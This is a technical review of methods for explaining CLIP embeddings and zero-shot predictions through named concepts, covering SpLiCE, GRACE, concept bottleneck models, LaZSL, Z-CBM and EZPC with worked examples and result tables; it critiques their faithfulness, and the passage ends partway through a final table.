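Because binding is lost, two different images can have identical explanations. A bird with a red head and black wings and one with a black head and red wings both yield "red, black, head, wings". If CLIP gives captions of the two birds almost the same score, that list may explain the score faithfully, even though the image embedding contains more information. But the list can't explain a decision that depended on which part was red.

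Adding combinations such as "red head" to the list would solve this, but the list grows quickly. Eight colours and eight shapes require 16 entries as separate concepts and 64 as combinations. The artificial objects of Uselis and colleagues have three properties with 50 possible values each, so they require 150 entries as separate concepts and 125,000 as combinations.

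## Can an embedding be rewritten as a list of named concepts?

A sparse autoencoder learns directions that someone then has to name. Other methods start with a fixed vocabulary, embed every entry with CLIP's text encoder, and look for a few entries whose embeddings add up to the image's embedding. Every direction has a name from the start, but the list can't include a concept that is missing from the vocabulary.

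### SpLiCE

The best-known method of this kind is SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. Its vocabulary contains the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a large web collection used to train many versions of CLIP. Bhalla and colleagues removed near-duplicates so that no two entries had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

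SpLiCE allows only positive weights, so the modality gap is an obstacle, because a positive sum of text embeddings tends to stay in the region where texts lie. The program therefore subtracts the average image embedding from the image and the average vocabulary embedding from each word, then scales all the results to length 1. With z for the centred image embedding and C for a table with one centred word per column, it solves

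minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σⱼ wⱼ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

This loss is nearly the same as the simplest sparse autoencoder's, but SpLiCE solves for each image's weights separately and keeps the dictionary fixed. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) draws the same contrast. Adding the average image embedding back to Cw and rescaling gives a vector that can replace the original image embedding in zero-shot classification.

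Bhalla and colleagues ruled out negative weights because most concepts, such as "tiger", have no opposite. Even antonyms don't point in opposite directions in CLIP. Across 71 pairs, the average similarity after centring was 0.14, where opposite directions would give −1. A word and the same word after "not" had a similarity of 0.61. When the researchers allowed negative weights, the reconstructions improved slightly, but the lists matched human captions less well.

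The method also assumes that embeddings combine linearly. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two ImageNet photographs in opposite corners of a blank image and approximated the combined image's embedding with a weighted sum of the two photographs' separate embeddings. The best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average. But the sum had a cosine similarity of only 0.76 with the real embedding, which leaves about 42% of the embedding's squared length unexplained.

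### How much a short list preserves

Bhalla and colleagues recommend lists of 10 to 30 concepts, partly because earlier research found that people best understand explanations with fewer than 32. With 20 to 35 concepts per image, the reconstructions gave these zero-shot accuracies:

| Dataset | Original CLIP embeddings | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67% | 66% |
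| STL10 (objects) | 96% | 96% |
| VOC2007 (objects) | 92% | 83% |

With 512 concepts, as many as the embedding has dimensions, SpLiCE matched CLIP's 55.2% on ImageNet. Nobody can read a list that long, though.

ImageNet is harder to classify from short lists of concepts because many of its classes are animals with long names, such as the red-breasted merganser. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy significantly. However, a list that begins with "red-breasted merganser" repeats the label instead of explaining it. The same applies to any class whose name is already in the vocabulary, so accuracy can be high even when the list is uninformative.

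The lists are more useful for summarising a collection of photographs. For ImageNet's monarch butterflies, a frequent concept was "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation pictures did contain purple flowers. For the class "woman" in CIFAR-100, two of the ten most common concepts were "bra" and "swimwear". Bhalla and colleagues found women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed, in at least 70 of 600 pictures. But "doll" ranked seventh for kimonos, although every picture showed a real person, so that association must come from CLIP or from the decomposition.

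### Two lists for one embedding

Suppose "red" has the embedding (1, 0), "striped" has (0, 1), and an image of a candy cane has (0.6, 0.8). If the vocabulary contains only those two words, the exact decomposition is

0.6 × red + 0.8 × striped

Now add the phrase "candy cane" with the embedding (0.6, 0.8). A second exact decomposition appears:

1.0 × candy cane

Both are exact, so SpLiCE picks the second, whose weights sum to 1.0 instead of 1.4. The sparse autoencoder used a single zebra feature for the same reason. Adding a phrase to the vocabulary removed "red" and "striped" from the explanation, even though the image and the model have not changed.

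In practice, SpLiCE's lists consist mostly of nouns. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is because the sparsity penalty favours shorter lists, and "lemon" is shorter than "yellow" plus "fruit". This is a drawback for anyone who wants to know which attributes led to a label, because the lists tend to name whole objects rather than the properties that distinguish them.

Synonyms cause a different problem. If "couch" and "sofa" had identical embeddings, a total weight of 0.6 could be split between them in any proportion without changing the reconstruction or the penalty. Real synonyms differ slightly, so one split is usually best, but a small change in the image can move the weight from one word to the other. The vocabulary's 0.9 similarity limit removes only the closest duplicates.

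### Missing words

If "striped" is missing from the vocabulary and only "red" remains, the best list for the candy cane is 0.6 × red, which leaves (0, 0.8) unexplained. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, proved a general lower bound on this kind of error. Let δ be the smallest distance between the true concept directions and anything that the vocabulary's vectors can form. The total reconstruction error is then at least

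σ × δ

where σ measures how strongly the weakest of the true concepts varies in the data.

The theorem probably has little bearing on SpLiCE's own vocabulary, because it allows any weights, positive or negative, on any number of words. With 15,000 words in 512 dimensions, such combinations can almost certainly form every vector, which makes δ zero. SpLiCE's errors come mainly from the requirement that the weights be few and positive. When a word is missing from the vocabulary, other words take its place, which makes the gap harder to notice. Bhalla and colleagues found that SpLiCE described CLIP's representation of curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Together these words describe the breed well, but a reader who doesn't know it might think the model had found a poodle.

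Zhao and colleagues avoid a fixed vocabulary by learning perpendicular directions from the image embeddings and rotating them so that each image depends strongly on only a few. With similar numbers of concepts, their reconstructions were closer to the original embeddings than SpLiCE's. They still have to name the directions, using the ChatGPT sentences from TextSpan.

The effect of the vocabulary depends on the measure used. On CIFAR-100, Bhalla and colleagues got almost the same accuracy and reconstruction quality with 10,000 words from COCO captions as with 10,000 words from LAION. Cutting either vocabulary to 5,000 words lowered accuracy but not reconstruction quality. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which describes directions computed from CLIP's weights, favours ConceptNet, a multilingual collection of more than 1.3 million concepts, because its synonyms and rare terms allow closer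 approximations with few words. But a larger vocabulary also offers more alternative descriptions, such as "candy cane" and "red, striped", and the closeness of the approximation doesn't settle which is the better explanation.

### GRACE

SpLiCE solves a new problem for every image, without regard to how other images decompose. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, instead train one model, GRACE, on a whole collection. GRACE leaves the original encoders unchanged and computes a list in four steps:

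1. **Evidence:** take the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each word in the vocabulary.
2. **Gating:** multiply each similarity by a number between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the image embedding.
3. **Weights:** divide the results by 0.05, take exponentials and scale them to sum to 1. This operation is called softmax.
4. **Reconstruction:** add up the word embeddings with these weights and multiply the sum by a matrix Q.

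Gating is there because synonyms all resemble the image about equally. In this example with three words, it removes the duplicate:

| | Similarity | Gate | Product | Final weight | Weight without gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "zebra" | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| "zebras" | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| "striped" | 0.26 | 0.6 | 0.156 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The matrix Q is orthogonal, so it moves the words towards the images without changing any angle or distance between words.

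GRACE does not try to reproduce each image embedding exactly. Peirone and colleagues argue that this is impossible with words alone, because images and texts are arranged differently. Their loss has two main aims instead. Each reconstruction should be closer to its own original than to the other images' originals, and any two reconstructions should be as similar to each other as the two originals were. Writing Z for the table of original embeddings and Z̃ for the reconstructions, the second aim is to minimise

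‖Z̃Z̃ᵀ − ZZᵀ‖²

Two images with embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6. If GRACE reconstructs them as (0.96, 0.28) and (0.352, 0.936), both reconstructions are inexact, but their similarity is still 0.6, and each is closer to its own original embedding than to the other image's. This would be a good result by GRACE's criterion, but SpLiCE's loss would penalise both errors.

One more term favours short lists, and another favours similar lists for images in the same category. The category term needs labels, such as ImageNet's class names, which could end up in the explanations. In a test on videos, though, removing this term hardly changed how well a few concepts could predict the main activity.

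Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a GRACE list has no natural cutoff. With a vocabulary of 2,139 words for video, the 50 largest weights made up only 73% of the total, and a 50-word list is already longer than Bhalla and colleagues recommend.

### Results on images and video

Peirone and colleagues compared GRACE with SpLiCE and EXPLAIN-R. *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* presents EXPLAIN-R, which trains a substitute for CLIP's embedding built from concepts evident in the image. EXPLAIN-R normally takes these concepts from captions written by a separate model. All three methods used CLIP ViT-B/32, and GRACE and EXPLAIN-R were trained on ImageNet. "Agreement" measures how well the reconstructions preserve the original model's predictions. Peirone and colleagues call this faithfulness, but it concerns only the outputs, so it is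 a weaker requirement than faithfully explaining the model.

| | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet agreement | Flowers102 accuracy | Flowers102 agreement | Food101 accuracy | Food101 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.9% | – | 63.4% | – | 80.9% | – |
| SpLiCE | 42.9% | 51.3% | – | 26.1% | – | 51.8% |
| EXPLAIN-R | 50.8% | 50.2% | 15.5% | 16.6% | 45.9% | 45.8% |
| GRACE | 48.0% | 60.2% | 32.1% | 41.8% | 62.7% | 66.8% |

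GRACE agrees with CLIP more often than the other two on all three datasets, but about 40% of its ImageNet predictions and 58% of its flower predictions still differ from CLIP's. For those images, the concept list describes a vector that gives a different prediction from the one the list is supposed to explain.

The comparison with EXPLAIN-R also depends on where the concepts come from. When Peirone and colleagues gave EXPLAIN-R the words most similar to the image embedding instead of words from captions, its ImageNet accuracy rose to 52.5% and its agreement to 67.7%, both higher than GRACE's. GRACE remained ahead on flowers and food.

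In image-text search on Flickr30k, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 67.2% of images, GRACE for 48.5% and SpLiCE for 36.4%. The losses were smaller on video. With Perception Encoder, a newer image and video model, GRACE chose the right clip from five different videos 81.4% of the time, compared with 84.9% for the original embeddings and 79.0% for SpLiCE. SpLiCE was slightly more accurate than GRACE at recognising actions in another video collection, though GRACE's predictions were closer to the original model's.

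### Comparison with human judgements

A list might also be useful if it captures what people notice. ConVisBench, a set of 610 pairs of videos, contains human ratings of how similar each pair is in main action, subjects, objects, location and order of actions. Peirone and colleagues correlated these ratings with several automatic scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking:

| Method | What it compares | Average correlation | Correlation for location |
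|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | Each video with the other's caption | 0.517 | 0.444 |
| SpLiCE reconstruction | Each video with the other's caption | 0.447 | 0.319 |
| GRACE reconstruction | Each video with the other's caption | 0.415 | 0.320 |
| SpLiCE weights | The two videos' concept lists | 0.509 | 0.437 |
| GRACE weights | The two videos' concept lists | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| DINOv2 | The two videos' embeddings | 0.407 | 0.574 |

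Peirone and colleagues conclude that GRACE's concepts isolate meaningful information and filter out noise, because its concept weights outperform the original encoder. But the original encoder's embeddings are compared with captions, while GRACE's concept weights are compared between videos. When the comparison is the same, GRACE's reconstructions do worse than the original embeddings. GRACE's largest gain is for location, where DINOv2 does even better by comparing videos without any concepts. A fairer baseline would compare Perception Encoder's own embeddings of the two videos, but the published table includes video-to-video comparisons only for other encoders.

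The result also depends on the vocabulary. With 700 grouped verbs and nouns instead of 2,139 separate ones, GRACE's average correlation fell from 0.563 to 0.510, slightly below the original encoder's. A vocabulary of 414 concepts from GPT-5.4 gave 0.523. Accuracy at choosing the right clip changed by less than two points across the three vocabularies, so stable accuracy is weak evidence that the concept lists are stable. On still images, replacing ImageNet's vocabulary with LAION's lowered accuracy by less than a point on ImageNet but by seven points on flowers.

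Another experiment varied the map Q, using the 700-word vocabulary:

| Map from words to images | Right clip from five videos | Agreement with original | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 67.1% | 0.539 |
| Orthogonal (GRACE) | 81.4% | 77.9% | 0.510 |
| Any linear map | 81.3% | 79.9% | 0.483 |
| Small neural network | 81.1% | 80.4% | 0.479 |

Across these four versions, as the map gets more freedom, the reconstructions agree better with the original model but the lists agree less with people. A flexible map can compensate for badly chosen words, so training favors good ones less strongly.

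Gating made the lists less repetitive. Peirone and colleagues sorted the LAION vocabulary into 120 groups of related words and counted how many groups the top 25 concepts for each class came from. The median was 16 groups with gating and 9 without.

### What prompt learning changes

The same kind of decomposition also works on text embeddings. Prompt learning replaces the words around a class name, such as "a photo of a", with vectors trained to improve accuracy. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021), which introduced a widely used version called CoOp, tried to interpret these vectors by finding the word nearest to each. A few words fitted the task, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for pets, but together they made little sense, and the paper drew no firm conclusion.

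Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (*What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, 2026) examined the finished text embedding of each class instead of the separate vectors. They trained CoOp with 16 images per class on 11 datasets, then used SpLiCE's method to decompose each class's embedding into 10,000 common words before and after training. The class and vocabulary embeddings both come from text, so the modality gap does not affect the decomposition.

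On average, only 1.6 of the ten highest-ranked words stayed in the top ten after training, and 6.8 fell below rank 100. The change was greatest for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where accuracy also rose the most, by 60.3 percentage points. For the class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top 100, while "defend" and "baseman" entered the top ten. In other cases the obvious words stayed near the top, as "Fiat" and "convertible" did for a Fiat convertible, although "typewriter" and "poles" also rose.

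Kamiya and colleagues offer a geometric reason why unfamiliar words might rise. Let z be the class's current text embedding, f an image embedding and c the direction of a word, with z and f of length 1. Adding a little of the word changes the image-text score in proportion to

f·c − (f·z)(z·c)

Suppose the prompt embedding z is (1, 0) and the image embedding f is (0.6, 0.8). A word at (1, 0), parallel to the prompt, gives 0.6 − 0.6 × 1 = 0, so adding more of it has no effect. A word at (0, 1) gives 0.8. Training can therefore gain more from directions that the images have and the prompt lacks. But CoOp adjusts the prompt's vectors, not the word weights, so this is only an intuition about why the lists change.

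It is unclear how much of the change is real, because related words can replace one another in the decomposition even when the embedding barely moves. One could estimate this effect by decomposing "a photo of a" and "a picture of a" and counting how many of the top ten words differ. The full lists needed about 450 words to reach a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the learned embeddings, and Kamiya and colleagues did not measure how much the top ten alone could reconstruct.

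They also didn't test the words by intervention. If "baseman" helps CLIP recognise farmland, removing its direction from the learned embedding should lower accuracy more than removing a random direction of similar weight. Without such a test, we can't tell whether "baseman" stands for something useful that the vocabulary has no word for, which seems plausible with so few satellite terms, or just helps the sum of word directions match the learned embedding. Across the 11 datasets, larger changes in the lists went with larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.64), but EuroSAT is an extreme point, and the correlation doesn't show which words mattered.

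### Reconstruction and use

Even a perfect reconstruction isn't enough to establish which concepts the model's score depends on. In the candy cane example, the lists "0.6 red, 0.8 striped" and "1.0 candy cane" reconstruct the same embedding exactly. Removing "striped" from the first list changes the embedding to (0.6, 0) and lowers the score for any striped thing. The second list has no "striped" to remove, so a test using that list would find that the score doesn't depend on stripes.

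Imperfect reconstructions are even weaker evidence. Bhalla and colleagues replaced the vocabulary with 15,000 random directions, which have no meaning. By cosine similarity, the random directions often reconstructed CLIP's embeddings about as well as the words did, but the words preserved zero-shot accuracy far better. Their explanation is that CLIP's embeddings also contain non-semantic information, which the words leave out. That may be right, but a vocabulary of text embeddings also has an advantage in zero-shot accuracy because the class labels are text embeddings too.

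Interventions are more informative. When Bhalla and colleagues set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses on faces fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. So the words were well chosen, and the edit was fairly specific. But the classifier in this test received SpLiCE's reconstructions, which are built from the listed concepts, so removing "glasses" necessarily changed its input. A classifier given the original CLIP embedding could still detect glasses from information the list left out.

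Peirone and colleagues ran a related test on pairs of similar videos, deleting the concept with the largest weight and computing the pair's similarity again. In their examples, the similarity score dropped sharply with SpLiCE and hardly changed with GRACE. They count this in GRACE's favour because the videos still had much in common. The result shows that GRACE spreads its weight over more concepts, but not which of them Perception Encoder relied on, because the test changes only the concept lists. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between GRACE's concepts and the model's behaviour.

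User studies have a similar limit. In one by Bhalla and colleagues, participants saw 20 ImageNet pictures that the model had classified correctly, and rated SpLiCE's concepts as more relevant to the images and more informative than those of two other methods. For a zebra on dry grass, "zebra", "stripes" and "savanna" would all look relevant, regardless of which one led the model to its label.

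## Can a zero-shot classifier decide through concepts people can read?

SpLiCE's lists describe embeddings that CLIP has already computed, and CLIP can label an image without them. Other classifiers compute the label from concept scores, so a wrong score can cause a wrong label, and correcting the score can fix the label. DAP, the attribute method of Lampert and colleagues, was an early example, but people had to fill in its table of attributes by hand. Later classifiers are designed to keep the readable concept scores and still accept any class name, as CLIP does.

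### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model turns an image into scores for named concepts, then predicts the class from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the design under this name in 2020. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write its usual form as

class(x) = the k that maximises [W_F W_C φ(x)]ₖ

Here φ(x) is the image embedding, W_C has one row of weights per concept, and W_F has one row per class. Suppose a photograph scores 0.9 for stripes and 0.7 for hooves under W_C. If the rows of W_F are (2, 1) for zebra and (2, −1) for tiger, the photograph scores 2.5 for zebra and 1.1 for tiger.

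The original version learns from images that people have labelled with both a class and a set of concepts. Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, give its training objective as

loss = error on the class + α × Σᵢ error on concept i

where α sets how much the concepts count. Concept labels are more expensive than class labels, so later versions had a language model write the concepts and used CLIP to detect them. But these versions still learned W_F from labelled images of the target classes.

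This is why the usual form can't take new classes. An okapi has striped legs and hooves, and the concept layer may detect both, but W_F has no row for "okapi" until someone supplies labelled okapis. A zero-shot version has to get that row from somewhere else, such as a list of attributes or the class name. (Dropping the learned W_F has another advantage, because with enough concepts it can find the right class even from meaningless ones.)

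### Attributes that attend to image regions

Before CLIP, and for some time after, researchers built the row from human attribute lists. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *TransZero++*, also linked each attribute to a place in the image. Their network divides the image into a grid of regions. For an attribute such as "yellow bill", it compares the attribute's word vector with every region, turns the results into attention weights that sum to 1, and uses them to average the regions' features. It then scores that average for "yellow bill". A second branch goes from regions to attributes, and training pushes the two branches to agree.

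If ψ(x) and Ψ(x) are the two branches' lists of attribute scores, the score for class c is

[αψ(x) + (1 − α)Ψ(x)]·z_c + b_c

The list z_c contains the class's attribute values, so adding a class requires only a new list. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with 312 attributes, TransZero++ correctly classified 78.3% of images from 50 unseen species.

The model's attribute scores may not reflect what is visible in an image, because one part of training pushes every image's scores towards its class's list. A bird with hidden feet therefore has the same target for foot colour as one with visible feet, and the network can lower the error by recognising the species from the head and inferring the colour of the feet. When both seen and unseen classes are possible answers, part of each class's score also comes from b_c rather than from any attribute. Its value is +1 for unseen classes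 and −1 for seen ones, which corrects the bias towards seen classes.

### Concepts from a language model

CUB's attribute lists would have 62,400 entries if each species had one value per attribute. In *Interpretable Zero-shot Learning with Infinite Class Concepts*, Ye, Gowda and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for 100 visual concepts per class, each no more than three words long. For animals and birds, they made the request five times per class. This gives up to 25,000 phrases for 50 animals, which they grouped into 200 clusters of similar meaning.

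Many of the phrases were useless for classifying pictures. Even when the prompt asked for visual features, language models produced phrases such as "vital role in ecosystems" and "cunning behavior". Ye and colleagues therefore rated each cluster on two measures. Transferability depends on the cluster's entropy,

−Σ p(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is a probability for class y based on how often the cluster occurs with it. The entropy is high when many classes share the concept. Discriminability is the third-highest of these class probabilities for animals, and the tenth-highest for birds and scenes. In the paper's example with four animals, "furry" applies to all of them and separates none, while "horn" applies only to the giraffe and can't help with other classes. A concept that two or three classes share does better on the combined rating.

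For animals, Ye and colleagues kept 60 clusters and added them to the 85 human-defined attributes. With their own classifier, accuracy on unseen classes rose from 69.6% to 76.6% for animals and from 73.5% to 76.6% for birds. With ZeroDiff, a stronger method that generates artificial training features for unseen classes, accuracy rose by only 0.7 points for animals and 0.4 points for birds.

The rating doesn't use images, so it can't directly measure whether a concept is visible. If the language model listed "nocturnal" for four animals, that phrase could rate as highly as a visible feature with the same distribution. The filter removes concepts that are too common or too rare, so it can miss non-visual concepts that are neither.

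Ye and colleagues did not use CLIP to embed the concepts, because its training data may have included pictures of the supposedly unseen classes. The classifiers below all use CLIP, so they are "zero-shot" only in the looser sense used by Radford and colleagues.

### Written descriptions and random words

In 2023, Menon and Vondrick proposed a simple way to make CLIP classify by description. A language model lists useful visual features for each class, and CLIP compares the image with a phrase for each one, such as "a photo of a zebra, which has black and white stripes". The class's score is the average:

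score(x, c) = (1/M) Σᵢ v·tᵢ

Here v is the image embedding and t₁ to t_M are the embeddings of the class's M phrases. If three phrases about zebras score 0.31, 0.27 and 0.26, the zebra class scores their average, 0.28. Readers can see how much each phrase contributes to the score, and the method needs no training.

But an average of dot products is the dot product with the average:

(1/M) Σᵢ v·tᵢ = v·t̄

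The classifier is therefore ordinary CLIP with an averaged text embedding, t̄, much as Radford and colleagues averaged embeddings over 80 templates. Replacing the phrases with any others that have the same average embedding would leave every image's score unchanged. The phrases also contain the class name, so a high score for "a zebra, which has stripes" may come from "zebra" rather than "stripes".

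Roth and colleagues tested the descriptions that year by replacing them with random words, in a method called WaffleCLIP. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Zero-Shot Learning with Locally-Aligned Vision-Language Model*, compare both methods with others, including CuPL, which has a language model write customised prompts, and their own method, LaZSL. These are the accuracies for CLIP ViT-B/16:

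| Dataset | CLIP | Descriptions | Random words | CuPL | LaZSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 67.9% | 68.1% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| CUB | 56.0% | 57.1% | 56.9% | 56.4% | 60.3% |
| Pets | 88.1% | 86.9% | 86.5% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Food101 | 88.4% | 88.5% | 89.1% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Places365 | 39.3% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 39.8% | 42.0% |
| Average | 67.7% | 68.1% | 68.3% | 69.2% | 69.7% |

Random words helped slightly more than descriptions. Averaging over varied phrases seems to be enough to raise accuracy, so the gain is no evidence that CLIP used the stripes and hooves in the descriptions. The descriptions may still carry some information about birds, since they beat random words on CUB with all three sizes of CLIP that Chen and colleagues list, though by only 0.2 to 1.2 points.

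### Matching regions to attributes

LaZSL compares the descriptions with parts of the image instead of the whole. It cuts 60 to 90 random crops from each image and drops those that resemble the whole image less than average. It matches the remaining crops to the class's attributes by optimal transport, a method for moving goods from several sources to several destinations over the shortest total distance. The crops are the sources, the attributes are the destinations, and the distance between a crop and an attribute is 1 minus their similarity.

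Suppose two crops of a bird have these similarities with two attributes:

| | "a yellow bill" | "a forked tail" |
|---|---|---|
| Crop with the head | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Crop with the tail | 0.22 | 0.26 |

Each crop sends half of the total weight, and each attribute receives half. The plan with the highest weighted similarity sends the head crop's weight to the bill and the tail crop's weight to the tail, for a score of 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.28. A plain average of all four similarities would be 0.245. The actual program finds a slightly smoother plan and mixes each crop's similarity with the whole image's in a ratio of four to one.

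In the table, LaZSL's largest gain over plain descriptions was 3.2 points, on birds, which makes sense if small details distinguish the species. On ImageNet-A it reached 56.2%, compared with 49.2% for descriptions. It takes 0.070 seconds per image instead of 0.015.

The plan is a less reliable explanation than it looks. It must give every attribute its full share of the matching weight, so it matches "a forked tail" to some crop even when the bird's tail is out of the picture. The crops are also large. In the best setting, each side is at least 60% of the image's shorter side, so a crop of a square photograph covers at least 36% of it and usually contains more than a bill. Using many crops may also help classification regardless of the text, so a useful control would run the same matching with random words.

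### Z-CBM

Yamaguchi and colleagues get rid of the per-class descriptions. Their zero-shot concept bottleneck model, Z-CBM, draws on about five million noun phrases from image captions, and classifies an image in three steps:

1. Retrieve the 2,048 phrases whose CLIP embeddings are most similar to the image's.
2. Find weights w for these phrases that minimise ‖v − Fw‖² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|, where v is the image embedding and F holds the phrase embeddings.
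3. Choose the class whose name is closest to the rebuilt embedding, Fw.

Z-CBM's second step resembles SpLiCE's sparse decomposition but allows negative weights. For a photograph of a West Highland white terrier on a sofa, the largest weights went to "not maltese dog terrier", "beige blanket coat", "white wheaten dog" and "modern sofa". Z-CBM labelled the photograph correctly, while a trained bottleneck model with a fixed vocabulary relied mainly on clothing concepts and predicted "pajamas".

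Z-CBM averaged 54.28% accuracy on 12 datasets, slightly above the 53.73% of CLIP ViT-B/32. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that rebuilding the image from text embeddings narrows the modality gap. The advantage disappears with the strongest encoder they tried, where Z-CBM lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.85% to 83.40%.

We can learn little about the phrases from matching CLIP's accuracy, though. A weighted sum of 2,048 phrase embeddings can come very close to almost any vector of 512 numbers, especially since the penalty λ is only 0.00001. If Fw is nearly equal to v, the label will almost always be the same, whichever phrases make up the sum.

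A test on the CUB bird dataset is more informative because people had labelled the concepts. With the dataset's 312 attributes as its vocabulary, Z-CBM had a concept accuracy of 60.49%, compared with 71.61% for a bottleneck model trained on the labels and 45.61% for another CLIP-based bottleneck model. Adding true attributes to Z-CBM's list of concepts and solving for the weights again also raised its accuracy at naming the species.

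### EZPC

SpLiCE and Z-CBM solve a separate problem for each image. EZPC, which Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues published in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (March 2026), instead learns one matrix for all images.

Write v for the image embedding and t for the embedding of a class name, both as rows of d numbers with length 1. The matrix A has d rows and m columns, one column per concept. Multiplying by A projects both embeddings into the concept space:

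c_x = vA and c_k = tA

The score for class k is the sum of the products, concept by concept:

score(x, k) = Σⱼ c_x,ⱼ × c_k,ⱼ

A concept contributes a lot when both the image and the class name activate it strongly. If "black and white stripes" has an activation of 0.5 for the image and 0.6 for the class name "zebra", it adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to the zebra's score. A new class needs only a name, because tA supplies the row of weights that an ordinary bottleneck model would have to learn.

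Training leaves CLIP unchanged and adjusts only A. It starts from Φ, a matrix whose columns are the CLIP text embeddings of the concepts' names, and balances two losses. The matching loss keeps A close to those names:

L_match = (1/dm) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Φᵢⱼ)²

The reconstruction loss keeps the predictions close to CLIP's. For each image, the program uses softmax to convert EZPC's class scores and CLIP's into two sets of probabilities, p and q. It then averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the images:

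L_recon = average of Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The divergence is zero when the two sets are identical. If CLIP gives zebra 0.6 and tiger 0.4 but EZPC gives each 0.5, it is 0.02. The total loss is

L = L_match + λ L_recon

with λ usually set to 1, and to 5 for birds and scenes. Neither loss uses the images' labels, since the target is CLIP's own output.

The concepts come from lists that GPT-3 had written for each dataset's class names, 4,751 of them for ImageNet. Ozdemir and colleagues trained A with 80% of the classes and held out the rest. They then offered all the classes as answers and calculated the harmonic mean of the accuracies on seen and unseen classes. All methods used CLIP RN50, one of the original models:

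| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | CUB | ImageNet-1k | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.408 | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.362 |
| EZPC | 0.403 | 0.682 | 0.465 | 0.481 | 0.352 |
| Z-CBM | 0.365 | 0.585 | 0.189 | 0.462 | 0.357 |
| SpLiCE | 0.270 | 0.389 | 0.070 | 0.300 | 0.282 |

EZPC stays within about one point of CLIP except on ImageNet-1k, where it scores nearly five points lower. It beats Z-CBM and SpLiCE on every dataset except Places365, where Z-CBM is slightly ahead.

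The comparison favours EZPC somewhat, because it trains on images from each dataset and the other two don't. GPT-3 also had the names of the held-out classes when it wrote the concepts. But EZPC's advantage doesn't seem to depend much on this. When A was trained only on ImageNet-100 and tested on a mixture of those classes and CUB's birds, EZPC reached 0.515 and CLIP 0.526.

EZPC is also much faster than SpLiCE and Z-CBM. On an NVIDIA H100 processor, the median time per image was 5.77 milliseconds for CLIP, 5.90 for EZPC, 339 for SpLiCE and 542 for Z-CBM.

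Many of its explanations look sensible. The top concepts for cardinals included "a red crest on the head", but also "a pack of dholes", a kind of wild dog. For a picture of the sea, "a hammock" ranked among the top ten, although the picture didn't contain one. Because each term multiplies an image activation by a class activation, a concept that is strongly associated with the class name can rank high on weak visual evidence.

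Ozdemir and colleagues also checked whether a concept's activation falls on the right part of the image, using one species, the indigo bunting, and two hand-picked concepts. The strongest activation for "a blue-gray body" was on the bird in 96.7% of the images, compared with 1.7% for "a red face". This shows that the first concept responds to the bird, although about half of its activation fell outside it. The second concept was an easy contrast because indigo buntings don't have red faces. A harder test would use two concepts that are both true of the bird, such as its bill and its wings, and check that they activate different parts of the image.

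### Is EZPC faithful by construction?

Ozdemir and colleagues argue that EZPC's explanations are faithful by construction, because the concept terms add up to the score that determines the label. If "stripes" contributes 0.30 to EZPC's own score, deleting that term lowers the score by exactly 0.30.

EZPC's score only approximates CLIP's, though. The two models chose the same label for 92.9% of images on ImageNet-100 but only 72.4% on ImageNet-1k. For the other 27.6% of ImageNet-1k images, EZPC's concepts explain a different label from the one CLIP chose. Even where the labels agree, the two models may have reached them differently.

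The names of the concepts are a bigger problem. Substituting the projections into the sum gives

score = v A Aᵀ tᵀ

so the predictions depend on A only through the product AAᵀ. (This is the form of Akata and colleagues' compatibility score, with AAᵀ in place of W. Akata is also one of EZPC's developers.) For any m × m orthogonal matrix Q, replacing A with AQ leaves that product unchanged, just as rotating CLIP's embeddings leaves its scores unchanged.

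In an example with only two concepts, stripes and hooves, the photograph is at (0.6, 0.8), "zebra" is at (0.8, 0.6) and "tiger" is at (0.96, 0.28). In the first version of A, stripes point along (1, 0) and hooves along (0, 1). In the second, stripes point along (0.8, 0.6) and hooves along (−0.6, 0.8).

| | Stripes' share of "zebra" | Hooves' share of "zebra" | Zebra score | Tiger score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
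| First A | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Second A | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

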